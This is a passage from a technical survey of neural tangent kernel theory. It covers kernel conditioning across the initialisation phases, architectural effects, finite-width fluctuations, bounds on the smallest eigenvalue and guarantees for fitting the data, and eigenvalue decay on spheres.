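In the ordered phase, $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ both tend to $q^*/(1-\chi_1)$, so the NTK tends to a constant block with a single nonzero eigenvalue. The bulk depends on how fast the gap between them closes. Subtracting the two recursions gives

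$$a_{\ell+1}-b_{\ell+1}=\chi_1(a_\ell-b_\ell)+q^*(1-c_{\ell+1})+\big(\chi_1-R'(c_\ell)\big)b_\ell.$$

The last two terms are proportional to $1-c_\ell$, which shrinks like $\chi_1^\ell$. Each layer multiplies the existing gap by $\chi_1$ and adds a new contribution of order $\chi_1^\ell$. After $L$ layers there are $L$ contributions of order $\chi_1^L$, so the bulk eigenvalues are of order $L\chi_1^L$. With $\chi_1=0.9$, going from depth 20 to depth 60 worsens the condition number by a factor of $0.9^{-40}/3\approx23$. The CK lacks the factor $L$, so its condition number worsens by a factor of 68.

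On the critical line, $a_L=Lq^*$. The correlation still tends to 1, but slowly. Expanding the map to second order around $c=1$ shows that $1-c_\ell$ is about $2/(R''(1)\,\ell)$, so the slope is $R'(c_\ell)\approx1-2/\ell$ whatever the activation, provided it is smooth. Now try $b_\ell=\beta\ell$ in the recursion. To leading order it gives $\beta=q^*-2\beta$, so $\beta=q^*/3$. The off-diagonal entries are one third of the diagonal ones, and the condition number tends to

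$$\frac{a+(n-1)a/3}{a-a/3}=\frac{n+2}{2}.$$

Twenty inputs give 11, and 1,000 inputs give 501. Depth no longer matters, except for a correction of order $1/L$.

The CK is worse conditioned than the NTK on the critical line because it depends only on the last hidden layer, where all inputs have nearly the same representation. The NTK includes the gradients of every layer. For two different inputs, the gradients with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$ have a correlation of about $(\ell/L)^2$, which is small in the early layers and averages one third over the whole network.

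In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entry $a_L$ grows like $\chi_1^L$, while the off-diagonal entry $b_L$ approaches the finite value $q^*c^*/(1-\chi_{c^*})$. The matrix divided by $a_L$ therefore tends to the identity, and the outlier eigenvalue merges with the bulk.

| | Ordered, $\chi_1<1$ | Critical, $\chi_1=1$ | Chaotic, $\chi_1>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest NTK eigenvalue | tends to $nq^*/(1-\chi_1)$ | $(n+2)Lq^*/3$ | grows like $\chi_1^L$ |
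| Bulk NTK eigenvalues | shrink like $L\chi_1^L$ | $2Lq^*/3$ | grow like $\chi_1^L$ |
| NTK condition number | grows like $n\chi_1^{-L}/L$ | tends to $(n+2)/2$ | tends to 1 |
| CK condition number | grows like $n\chi_1^{-L}$ | grows like $nL$ | tends to $1+nc^*/(1-c^*)$ |
| Largest stable step size | roughly constant | falls like $1/L$ | falls like $\chi_1^{-L}$ |

Xiao and colleagues computed exact kernels for 12 and 20 random inputs with the error function as the activation, and the condition numbers approached these limits in all three cases.

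### Perfect conditioning and useless predictions

In the chaotic phase, the condition number of a deep network's kernel is close to 1, so gradient descent learns every component of the targets at nearly the same speed. However, the trained network generalises poorly. Its average prediction at a new input $x$ at the end of training is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$, where $\Theta^{-1}$ is close to $I/a_L$. This prediction tends to zero with depth because $a_L$ grows without bound while the entries of $\Theta(x,X)$ stay bounded. The network memorises each training example separately, since correcting its output at one training input has almost no effect at any other input.

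The rate follows from the same quantities. If the targets sum to zero, the constant part of $\Theta(x,X)$ cancels against them. What remains is of order $L\chi_{c^*}^L$, and dividing by $a_L$ gives a prediction of order $L(\chi_{c^*}/\chi_1)^L$. Leaving aside the factor $L$, it decays over a depth of

$$\xi_*=\frac{1}{\ln\chi_1-\ln\chi_{c^*}}$$

layers. For $\chi_1=1.1$ and $\chi_{c^*}=0.9$, that is only about five. The CK has no exploding diagonal, so its predictions decay over $-1/\ln\chi_{c^*}$ layers, or 9.5 in this example. This fits what Xiao and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 images, where the CK predicted better than the NTK in deep chaotic networks.

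In the ordered phase the NTK has the form of a constant block plus $L\chi_1^L A$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the data and has a finite limit. The data-dependent part of $\Theta(x,X)$ carries the same factor $L\chi_1^L$, which cancels when $\Theta^{-1}$ multiplies it. So the final prediction still depends on the input, even at infinite depth. But gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number to get there, and apart from the factor $L$ that number grows by a factor of $e$ every

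$$\xi_1=-\frac{1}{\ln\chi_1}$$

layers, about 9.5 for $\chi_1=0.9$.

The 2019 draft of the paper concluded that ordered networks lose the ability to train and to generalise at the same depth. It added a fixed multiple of the identity, known as a ridge, to the kernel before inverting it. Once the bulk eigenvalues fall below the ridge, the network's predictions lose the information about individual inputs. The 2020 version drops the ridge and finds that ordered networks could generalise at any depth. I think the draft is closer to practice, since stopping training after a finite number of steps also leaves the small eigenvalues unused.

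On the critical line, the data-dependent part of the prediction falls only as $1/L$. Xiao and colleagues think this is why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers can still generalise.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test both depth scales, Xiao and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 16,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 weight scales and 20 depths. They set each learning rate to 0.3 times the predicted maximum for that network, so that overly large steps would not explain a failure to train. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted the training images perfectly but scored about 10 per cent on new ones, which is chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, test accuracy was better, but training accuracy fell with depth until the networks no longer trained. The curves for $\xi_*$ and $\xi_1$ closely followed the boundaries of these two regions of failure.

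A separate experiment tested the predicted maximum learning rate, which is $2/\lambda_{\max}$ when the loss is summed rather than averaged over the inputs. It used networks of width 2,048 and depths of 5, 10, 20 and 40, with ten weight scales, 1,000 training images, and learning rates from one tenth to ten times the predicted maximum. The agreement was excellent up to depth 20 but only reasonable at depth 40. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the NTK of a deep network of finite width is too random for the infinite-width value to be accurate.

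### Pooling, dropout and skip connections

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. If its last layer feeds all positions separately into the output, the NTK at large depth is essentially that of a fully connected network, because each convolution averages the kernel over neighbouring positions and after many layers only the uniform average is left.

Global average pooling averages the last layer over all $s$ positions before the output. This replaces $a$ with $b+(a-b)/s$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the bulk eigenvalues shrink by a factor of $s$. On the critical line, the condition number becomes $(ns+2)/2$. For 12 images of 6 by 6 pixels, pooling raises it from 7 to 217.

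The same factor helps in the chaotic phase, where pooling slows the growth of the diagonal and makes the test prediction $s$ times larger. In the ordered phase, the factor makes bad conditioning worse. Xiao and colleagues computed the test accuracy of the infinite-width kernels with 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, again on a 20-by-20 grid of weight scales and depths. They found a strip in the ordered phase where networks without pooling did much better, although pooling usually helps in image classification.

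Dropout switches off neurons at random during training. Applied to the last hidden layer, with each neuron kept with probability $\rho$, it raises the diagonal of the NTK by $(1/\rho-1)(a-\sigma_b^2)$ and leaves the other entries unchanged. The condition number in the ordered phase then stays finite at any depth. For 20 inputs, $\chi_1=0.9$ and $\rho=0.8$, its limit is between 81 and 90, depending on $\sigma_b$. But this change to the diagonal is equivalent to adding a ridge. By the calculation in the 2019 draft, the part of the prediction that distinguishes one test input from another then shrinks like $L\chi_1^L$, so the better condition number again comes with worse generalisation.

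Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Xiao and colleagues found that in a ReLU network with many such layers, each making a small change, the entries of the NTK grow exponentially with depth, while the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries tends to one quarter. The condition number tends to $(n+3)/3$, the same as for a critical ReLU network without skip connections. Rescaling the signal at every layer removes the exponential growth but does not change the condition number.

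Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-induced NTK*, study a different kind of shortcut, which connects hidden layers at regular intervals directly to the output, and take the depth to infinity instead of the width. They define a kernel from rescaled gradients and prove that its smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to the input dimension, while its largest singular value grows at most with the square of the number of shortcuts. For convenience, their proofs assume that every layer shrinks the distance between inputs. Without the shortcuts, this shrinking would push all inputs together, as in the ordered phase. The bounds do not carry over directly to standard residual networks, whose skip connections run between hidden layers.

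### ReLU has no chaotic phase of this kind

ReLU violates the smoothness assumption, and its critical line is the single point $\sigma_w^2=2$, $\sigma_b=0$. At this point, $1-c_\ell$ falls like $1/\ell^2$ and the slope of the map is about $1-3/\ell$. Repeating the calculation with 3 in place of 2 gives $b=a/4$ and a condition number of $(n+3)/3$, or 7.7 for 20 inputs.

This limit does not depend on the inputs, as long as they are all different, so depth can improve conditioning as well as worsen it. For the three similar inputs in the first section, with pairwise cosine 0.9, the condition number is 16.8 with one hidden layer and tends to 2 as a ReLU network gets deeper. For three orthogonal inputs, it rises from 1.6 to 2.

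In a ReLU network without biases, doubling a layer's weights doubles its outputs but leaves the correlations between them unchanged, so the correlation map is the same for every $\sigma_w$. Increasing the weight scale therefore does not produce the perfect conditioning associated with the chaotic phase. For these networks, "ordered" and "chaotic" only describe whether gradients shrink ($\sigma_w^2<2$) or grow ($\sigma_w^2>2$). Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* that, in all phases, the average off-diagonal entry of the NTK matrix stays at least a quarter of the average diagonal entry as depth and width grow together. An $n\times n$ matrix with those average entries has a condition number of at least $(n+3)/3$.

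### When depth is comparable to width

The results of Xiao and colleagues let the width go to infinity before the depth, so they describe networks much wider than they are deep. The critical ReLU network shows what goes wrong otherwise. Given the values in one layer, the squared length of the next is a sum of $m$ independent random terms. Relative to the previous squared length, it has mean 1 and variance $5/m$. These random factors multiply from layer to layer, so after $L$ layers the mean of the squared product is

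$$\left(1+\frac5m\right)^{L}\approx e^{5L/m}.$$

At fixed depth, this tends to 1 as the width grows, and the randomness disappears. If the ratio of depth to width, $L/m$, stays fixed, the randomness remains however large the network is.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that $\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]/\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2$ is of order $e^{5L/m}$ for critical ReLU networks. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/m_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/m$, so a few narrow layers can dominate. Seleznova and Kutyniok found the exact limit of this ratio in each phase. For $\sigma_w^2>2$ and $r=L/m$ it is

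$$\frac{e^{5r}}{2r}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-4r}}{4r}\right).$$

At $r=0.1$, the standard deviation of a diagonal entry is 67 per cent of its mean. At $r=1$, it is more than seven times the mean. Even at depth 40 and width 2,048, where Xiao and colleagues had trouble, the formula gives 27 per cent, though they used the error function as their activation, not ReLU. For $\sigma_w^2<2$ the relative variance tends to zero, but near the critical value it is small only in very wide networks.

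Tanh networks do have a true chaotic phase, and for these the evidence is experimental. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) randomly initialised many tanh and ReLU networks 200 times each, with widths from 50 to 500. In the ordered phase, the NTK was nearly deterministic at every depth. In the chaotic phase, its variance grew with depth and fell with width. Training changed the kernel more in deeper chaotic networks, but in ordered networks the change was small and did not grow with depth.

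Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, expand the statistics of the NTK in powers of $1/m$. They prove that for ReLU the mean of a diagonal entry equals its infinite-width value, with no correction at any order, although the entry for a single network may be far from that mean. They also show that critical initialisation prevents exponential growth with depth at every order in $1/m$. This is compatible with the factor $e^{5L/m}$, because each term in the factor's expansion in $1/m$ grows only like a power of $L$.

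The objection therefore applies most strongly to the chaotic phase. The infinite-width NTK describes deep networks best in the ordered phase, where it also predicts exponentially slow training. In the chaotic phase, the prediction of a condition number near 1 requires a network deep enough for $\chi_1^L$ to be large but still much wider than it is deep.

These theorems concern single entries of the matrix, so it is less clear how much the condition number fluctuates. A random factor common to all entries would change the largest stable learning rate but not the condition number. Hanin and Nica also proved that the first gradient step on a single input changes the diagonal entry by a relative amount of order $(L^2/md)\,e^{5L/m}$ per unit of learning rate. They conjecture that networks with small but nonzero $L/m$ can be stable enough to train while their kernels still adapt to the data.

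## The smallest eigenvalue and the guarantee of fitting the data

Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck while the network still makes errors. For wide enough networks with squared loss there is a proof that it does not, and the proof depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK. Write $\Theta^\infty$ for the infinite-width NTK matrix, $\lambda_0$ for its smallest eigenvalue and $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest absolute eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

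1. The limiting NTK is positive definite, so $\lambda_0>0$.
2. At initialisation, the network is wide enough that $\|\Theta(0)-\Theta^\infty\|<\lambda_0/2$.
3. The NTK stays within $\lambda_0/2$ of the limit for the whole of training.
4. Therefore the training error falls exponentially: $\|r(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t/n}\,\|r(0)\|^2$.

Weyl's inequality connects the distance between the matrices to their eigenvalues. Replacing one symmetric matrix with another moves each eigenvalue, in order of size, by at most the norm of the difference. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(t)$ is therefore at least $\lambda_0-\lambda_0/2=\lambda_0/2$, and

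$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2=-\frac2n\,r^\top\Theta\,r\le-\frac{\lambda_0}{n}\|r\|^2,$$

which gives the exponential bound. Ou and Zhuang (2025), in *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations*, state the theorem in this form for networks that store an image or a shape as a function of coordinates. Their short proof treats the kernel as constant and leaves its drift to separate stability bounds.

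The drift looks like a circular problem: the error shrinks if the kernel stays put, and the kernel stays put if the error shrinks fast enough. The way out is to measure how far the parameters can travel. Their speed is $\|J^\top r\|/n$, which is at most $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\|r\|/n$. As long as the kernel has not left the permitted region, $\|r\|$ decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t/2n}$, so the total distance is at most

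$$\frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\|r(0)\|}{\lambda_0}.$$

In the NTK parametrisation, this distance does not grow with the width $m$, and the change in the kernel over a fixed distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. A wide enough network therefore fits the data before its kernel can reach the edge of the region.

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) gives a related inequality for the gradient, which for the averaged loss becomes $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge(2\lambda_{\min}(\Theta)/n)\,\mathcal L$. Wherever the NTK is positive definite, the gradient is zero only if the loss is zero, so that part of parameter space contains no bad local minima.

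### When the limiting kernel is positive definite

Since $\Theta=JJ^\top$, the matrix is singular exactly when the gradients at the training inputs are linearly dependent. Two identical inputs have identical gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so the gradients at $x$ and $2x$ are also parallel. If the network also has only one hidden layer, more than $d$ pairs of opposite inputs make the gradients dependent, because $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=z$ for ReLU and so $f(x)-f(-x)$ is linear in $x$.

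A first-layer bias removes this difficulty. It acts like an extra input coordinate with a constant value, and two different inputs are never parallel once this coordinate is added.

Whether the NTK is singular also depends on the activation. With the identity activation, the network is linear in $x$, so without biases its NTK has rank at most $d$ and is singular when $n>d$. Any polynomial activation also gives a singular NTK for large enough $n$, because the network can only produce polynomials of bounded degree.

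It is often enough to study the CK, because in the recursion of the first section the limiting NTK is the Gaussian-process covariance $\Sigma^{L+1}$ plus a positive semidefinite matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is therefore at least that of $\Sigma^{L+1}$. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) gives an explicit lower bound on the determinant of this covariance for Lipschitz activations, without requiring Gaussian weights.

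### Two nearly identical inputs

Take two unit inputs separated by a small angle $\alpha$. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel $\kappa$, the eigenvalues are $2+\kappa(\cos\alpha)$ and

$$2-\kappa(\cos\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\pi}+\alpha^2.$$

The smaller eigenvalue is 0.085 at an angle of 10 degrees, 0.0059 at 1 degree and 0.00056 at 0.1 degrees, while the larger one approaches 4. The smaller eigenvalue has eigenvector $(1,-1)$, which corresponds to the difference between the two errors. Its term linear in the angle $\alpha$ comes from the kink in ReLU, because a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of the neurons are active on only one of the two inputs. With a smooth activation, the eigenvalue would fall faster, as $\alpha^2$.

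More data cannot repair this. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, use the fact that, for any pair of inputs in any data set,

$$\lambda_{\min}(\Theta)\le\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)-\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\|^2.$$

If just two of a million inputs are 1 degree apart, $\lambda_0$ is below 0.0059. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to the exponential kernel. It uses Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which implies that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is no larger than that of the two-by-two block for the closest pair of inputs.

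A lower bound is harder to prove, because many inputs together can make the gradients almost linearly dependent. Karhadkar and colleagues assume only that the inputs lie on the unit sphere in at least three dimensions and that each is at least $\delta$ away from every other input and from its negative. For one hidden ReLU layer, they prove that $\lambda_{\min}$ is at least of order $\delta^2/d^3$, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound is of the order of the smallest distance between two inputs, so a gap remains between $\delta^2$ and $\delta$. For deeper networks, the lower bound weakens to $\delta^4/d^3$, and the upper bound no longer depends on the separation.

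In these results, the smallest eigenvalue depends strongly on the dimension of the data. Among $n$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the closest two are about $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ apart, since there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. With 50,000 points, this is 0.00002 for $d=3$ and 0.97 for $d=784$. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore place the smallest eigenvalue between orders $1/n^2$ and $1/n$ in three dimensions. For uniformly random points, $d$ has to grow at least like $\log n$ to keep the eigenvalue from vanishing.

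### How wide the network has to be

Nguyen and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting NTK of deep ReLU networks, using the fact that random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. They expand the kernel in powers of the inner products between inputs. For inputs rescaled to length one, a typical inner product is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so its $r$-th power is of order $d^{-r/2}$. When $n$ is well below $d^{r/2}$, the off-diagonal entries in each row of the matrix of $r$-th powers add up to less than the diagonal entry, and the matrix is close to the identity. A larger $n$ relative to $d$ requires a higher power, which has a smaller weight in the kernel. The squared ReLU coefficient is 0.080 for $r=2$ and 0.0066 for $r=4$. If $n$ grows no faster than a fixed power of $d$, the smallest eigenvalue has the same order as the squared length of the inputs.

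Weyl's inequality can carry the eigenvalue bound from the limit to a finite network, but this argument requires a very wide network. Even if every entry of the NTK is within $\varepsilon$ of its limit, the norm of the difference can be as large as $n\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below $\lambda_0/(2n)$. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that, with the convergence rate available to them, this requires widths of order $n^4$. They then bounded the finite network's NTK directly, which requires only one layer of about $n$ neurons, at any position, and allows the other layers to be much narrower.

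The matrix $JJ^\top$ has rank at most $p$, so its smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if the network has at least $n$ parameters. A layer of $n$ neurons usually has far more parameters than that, so even $n$ neurons seem to be more than necessary.

Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved that for one hidden layer the parameter count is nearly the right criterion. They studied the lazy model in which only the first-layer weights train,

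$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt{md}}\sum_{k=1}^m (a_k\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_k\cdot x),$$

with random $w_k$ held fixed and $md$ adjustable numbers in the vectors $a_k$. Fitting $n$ labels means solving $n$ linear equations in $md$ unknowns. This is possible for every choice of labels exactly when the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue. With high probability it does as soon as

$$\frac{md}{(\log md)^C}\ge n$$

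for some constant $C$. The theorem assumes inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, an $n$ that grows like a power of $d$ but stays away from $d^2$, $d^3$ and so on, and an activation that is not a low-degree polynomial.

The eigenvalue is also bounded away from zero. When $n$ lies between $d$ and $d^2$, it tends to the variance of $\phi'(z)$ for a standard Gaussian $z$. The derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the limit is $1/4$, half the average eigenvalue of $1/2$. In a simulation with ReLU and $d=20$, the smallest eigenvalue became positive and the training error fell to zero, both very sharply, as $md$ passed $n$. The logarithmic factor is therefore probably an artefact of the proof. For a data set of MNIST's size (60,000 images of 784 pixels), $md$ passes $n$ at 77 neurons, though the digits are far from uniformly distributed on a sphere.

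Montanari and Zhong need so few neurons because they compare the finite and infinite kernels in relative terms. They show that $(1-\eta)\Theta^\infty\preceq\Theta\preceq(1+\eta)\Theta^\infty$, where $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{n/md}$ up to logarithms and $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. Each eigenvalue of $\Theta$ is therefore within a factor of $1\pm\eta$ of the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Theta^\infty$. Weyl's inequality gives the same absolute error bound for every eigenvalue, so large fluctuations in the top eigenvalue loosen the bound on the smallest one.

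The threshold applies to the linear model. A real network with $2m$ neurons can approximate any such model arbitrarily closely, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the approximation. The section on jamming covers the fitting threshold of fully trained networks.

Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) extended the parameter count to deep networks in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. The NTK is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each layer of weights, and they keep only the matrix for the weights between the last two hidden layers. If these weights outnumber the inputs by a factor that grows faster than $\log^8 n$, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of the order of the number of these weights. About $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer are then enough, up to logarithms. The logarithmic factor can be large, since $\log^8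 n$ is about 190 million for $n=50{,}000$. But in simulations of sigmoid networks with two hidden layers as wide as the input dimension $d$, the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with $d^2$ at ordinary sizes, as predicted.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) returns to widths of order $n$ and sharpens a 2023 result. Its failure probability falls exponentially in $m/n$, up to logarithms, whereas the earlier one fell only like $1/m$. The new bound depends on $\lambda_1$, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected CK of the first hidden layer.

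| Bound at initialisation | Network | Inputs | Sufficient width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | deep, ReLU | random, high-dimensional | $n$ in one layer |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | any $\delta$-separated points on a sphere | $nd^3/\delta^2$ |
| Montanari and Zhong | one hidden layer, lazy model | uniform on a sphere | $n/d$ |
| Bombari and colleagues | deep, smooth activation, widths at most a constant factor above the previous layer's | random, high-dimensional | $\sqrt n$ in each of the last two hidden layers |
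| Tsipory and colleagues | deep, smooth and bounded activation | equal length, $\lambda_1>0$ | $n/\lambda_1$ in every hidden layer |

### Keeping the eigenvalue positive during training

Proving that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero during training takes a wider network than proving that it starts that way. Tsipory and colleagues list the widths that earlier convergence proofs require. For deep networks, Du and colleagues needed order $n^4$ with gradient descent, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues needed $n^{24}$ with stochastic gradient descent. With 50,000 images, $n^{24}$ is about $10^{113}$. For one hidden layer the requirement falls to $n^{5/3}/d$, or to $n/d$ if one scales up the network's output enough to force lazy training. In all these proofs, the parameters stay close to their initial values.

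Tsipory and colleagues let the weights move far from initialisation and train with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added Gaussian noise. They tune weight decay so that without any data the weights would keep their initial distribution. By a form of the second law of thermodynamics, the distribution of the weights never moves further from its equilibrium, so an event that is extremely unlikely at initialisation remains unlikely throughout training. The proof applies this to the event that the NTK is nearly singular, which is why it needs that event to have exponentially small probability at initialisation.

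The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor. More noise strengthens the control over the kernel but raises the floor, and balancing the two requires widths of order $n^2$ for one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deep networks in the standard parametrisation. In experiments with one hidden layer, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction, while the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix stayed well above zero. The guarantee can therefore hold outside lazy training, at least with this kind of noise. The theorem does not cover ordinary mini-batch noise, which depends on the weights and differs between directions.

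*PC Layer* (2026) proposes a way to precondition weight matrices when training language models, and bounds the NTK's eigenvalues through the conditioning of those matrices. Bounding the norms of the weight matrices is enough to bound the largest eigenvalue from above. The lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue also requires a pyramidal architecture, in which layers do not widen towards the output.

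### A guarantee for the worst labels

In lazy training, each component of the error shrinks at the rate set by its own eigenvalue. The exponential bound uses the smallest eigenvalue for every component because it must hold for any labels, including those that put the whole error along the slowest eigenvector. Suppose the two inputs 1 degree apart have the same label and the network starts with output zero. The error then lies along $(1,1)$ and shrinks at about 680 times the rate set by the smallest eigenvalue. If the labels are opposite, the error lies along $(1,-1)$ and shrinks at exactly the rate set by the smallest eigenvalue.

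I think this objection rules out using $\lambda_0$ to predict ordinary training times. Near-duplicates in real data usually share a label, so the smallest eigenvalue mostly measures how long the network would take to memorise the exceptions, such as two almost identical images, one of them mislabelled. A large $\lambda_0$ also doesn't guarantee good predictions, as the deep chaotic networks of the previous section show. The width conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates them may still train well.

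For random labels, the worst case is much closer to the typical one. Such labels spread the squared error equally, on average, across all eigenvectors, so fitting them exactly requires learning the slowest directions too. Networks can do this with surprisingly few parameters. Bombari and colleagues cite experiments in which about a million parameters were enough to fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and 24 million were enough for 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both come to about 20 parameters per image, which is much closer to the minimum given by parameter counting than to the widths in the convergence proofs.

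## How fast the eigenvalues decay, and along which functions

A single near-duplicate among the inputs can change the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix by orders of magnitude. The rest of the spectrum is more stable. As the number of inputs $n$ grows, each of the larger eigenvalues, divided by $n$, converges to a value that depends only on the kernel and the input distribution. These limits are the eigenvalues of an operator that acts on functions instead of vectors.

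### From a matrix to an operator

For inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, the kernel turns a function $f$ into a new function

$$(Tf)(x)=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\Theta(x,x')\,f(x')\big].$$

An eigenfunction of $T$ is a function $e$ that $T$ only rescales, $Te=\mu e$. If we replace the expectation in $T$ with an average over the training inputs, the value of $Tf$ at $x_i$ becomes $\frac1n\sum_j\Theta_{ij}f(x_j)$, which is the matrix $\Theta/n$ applied to the values of $f$ at those inputs. So $\lambda/n$ approximates $\mu$, and the matrix eigenvector approximates the eigenfunction's values at the training inputs. *On some spectral properties of stochastic similarity matrices for data clustering* (2019) credits Baker with the first formal proof that the eigenvalues converge.

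*Entrywise error bounds for low-rank approximations of kernel matrices* (2024) uses a relation that makes the convergence easier to see. For a finite network, $\Theta/n$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which is the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the training inputs. The operator $T$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the whole distribution. The first average tends to the second by the law of large numbers.

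An error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in every eigenvalue would be larger than the smallest eigenvalues. Braun (2006), in *Accurate Error Bounds for the Eigenvalues of the Kernel Matrix*, proved bounds that scale with the eigenvalue, and *Relative concentration bounds for the spectrum of kernel matrices* (2018) also controls relative errors. But the operator usually has infinitely many eigenvalues and the matrix has only $n$, so the approximation must fail near the bottom of the spectrum.

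### Spherical harmonics

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The NTK then depends only on $u=x\cdot x'$, so rotating both inputs leaves it unchanged, and $T$ commutes with rotations. Functions on the sphere split into families that rotations map to themselves and that cannot be split further. These families are the spherical harmonics of degree $k=0,1,2,\dots$, which are certain polynomials of degree $k$ restricted to the sphere. Because $T$ commutes with rotations, it multiplies every function in the degree-$k$ family by the same number $\mu_k$. Every kernel that depends only on $u$, including the CK, therefore has the same eigenfunctions, and only the eigenvalues differ.

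On the circle, $d=2$, the harmonics of degree $k$ are $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$, and $\mu_k$ is a Fourier coefficient of the kernel as a function of the angle. For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, in the scaling of Bietti and Mairal, the integrals for even $k$ are

$$\mu_k^{\rm NTK}=\frac{2(k^2+3)}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2},\qquad \mu_k^{\rm CK}=\frac{4}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}.$$

At degree 1, the NTK eigenvalue is $1/2$ and the CK eigenvalue is $1/4$. Both kernels have eigenvalue zero at all other odd degrees. At even degrees $k$, the NTK eigenvalues fall like $k^{-2}$ and the CK eigenvalues like $k^{-4}$. At degree 10, they are 0.0021 for the NTK and 0.000041 for the CK.

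On the circle, the matrix approximates the operator's eigenvalues less accurately at high degrees. With 20 equally spaced inputs, the matrix eigenvalue divided by 20 is 0.159 for degree 2, compared with 0.158 for the operator. For degree 10, the highest that 20 points can represent, the matrix value is 2.4 times the operator's.

In $d$ dimensions, the NTK eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d}$ and the CK eigenvalues like $k^{-d-2}$. The eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upwards are zero because $f(x)-f(-x)$ is linear in $x$ for such a network (see the previous section). In lazy training, it therefore cannot learn a target such as $\cos3\theta$ at all. Biases in the first layer make these eigenvalues nonzero. If the biases start at zero, they add $\kappa_0(u)$ to the NTK. On the circle, this term contributes exactly $2/(\pi^2k^2)$ at every odd degree, so the odd eigenvalues decay at the same rate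 as the even ones. A second hidden layer also makes the odd eigenvalues nonzero.

Theorems about learning usually sort the eigenvalues by size and count each one as often as it occurs. There are about $k^{d-2}$ harmonics of degree $k$, up to a constant, so about $k^{d-1}$ of degree at most $k$. The $i$-th largest eigenvalue therefore has degree of order $i^{1/(d-1)}$, which gives

$$\text{NTK: } i^{-d/(d-1)},\qquad \text{CK: } i^{-(d+2)/(d-1)}.$$

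The exponents are $-2$ and $-4$ for $d=2$, and $-1.11$ and $-1.33$ for $d=10$. Going ten times further down the sorted list reduces the NTK eigenvalue 100-fold on the circle but only 13-fold in ten dimensions, even though $k^{-10}$ falls much faster with $k$ than $k^{-2}$ does.

Real inputs are not uniform on a sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, proved that the NTK eigenvalues of a deep ReLU network with biases decay as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ for any sufficiently regular input density on $d$-dimensional space that falls off fast enough at large distances. The bias acts as an extra coordinate, which lets them map the inputs to half of a sphere in $d+1$ dimensions. Their main step is to show that restricting the kernel to part of the sphere leaves the exponent unchanged. The theorem needs a density, so it does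 not cover inputs confined to a lower-dimensional surface, as images may be. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same exponent in its own setting.

### The kink at zero

The slow decay comes from the kink in ReLU. As in the earlier example of two nearly identical inputs, the kink makes the squared distance between the gradients at two inputs proportional to the angle $\theta$ between the inputs when $\theta$ is small. With a smooth activation, the squared distance is proportional to $\theta^2$.

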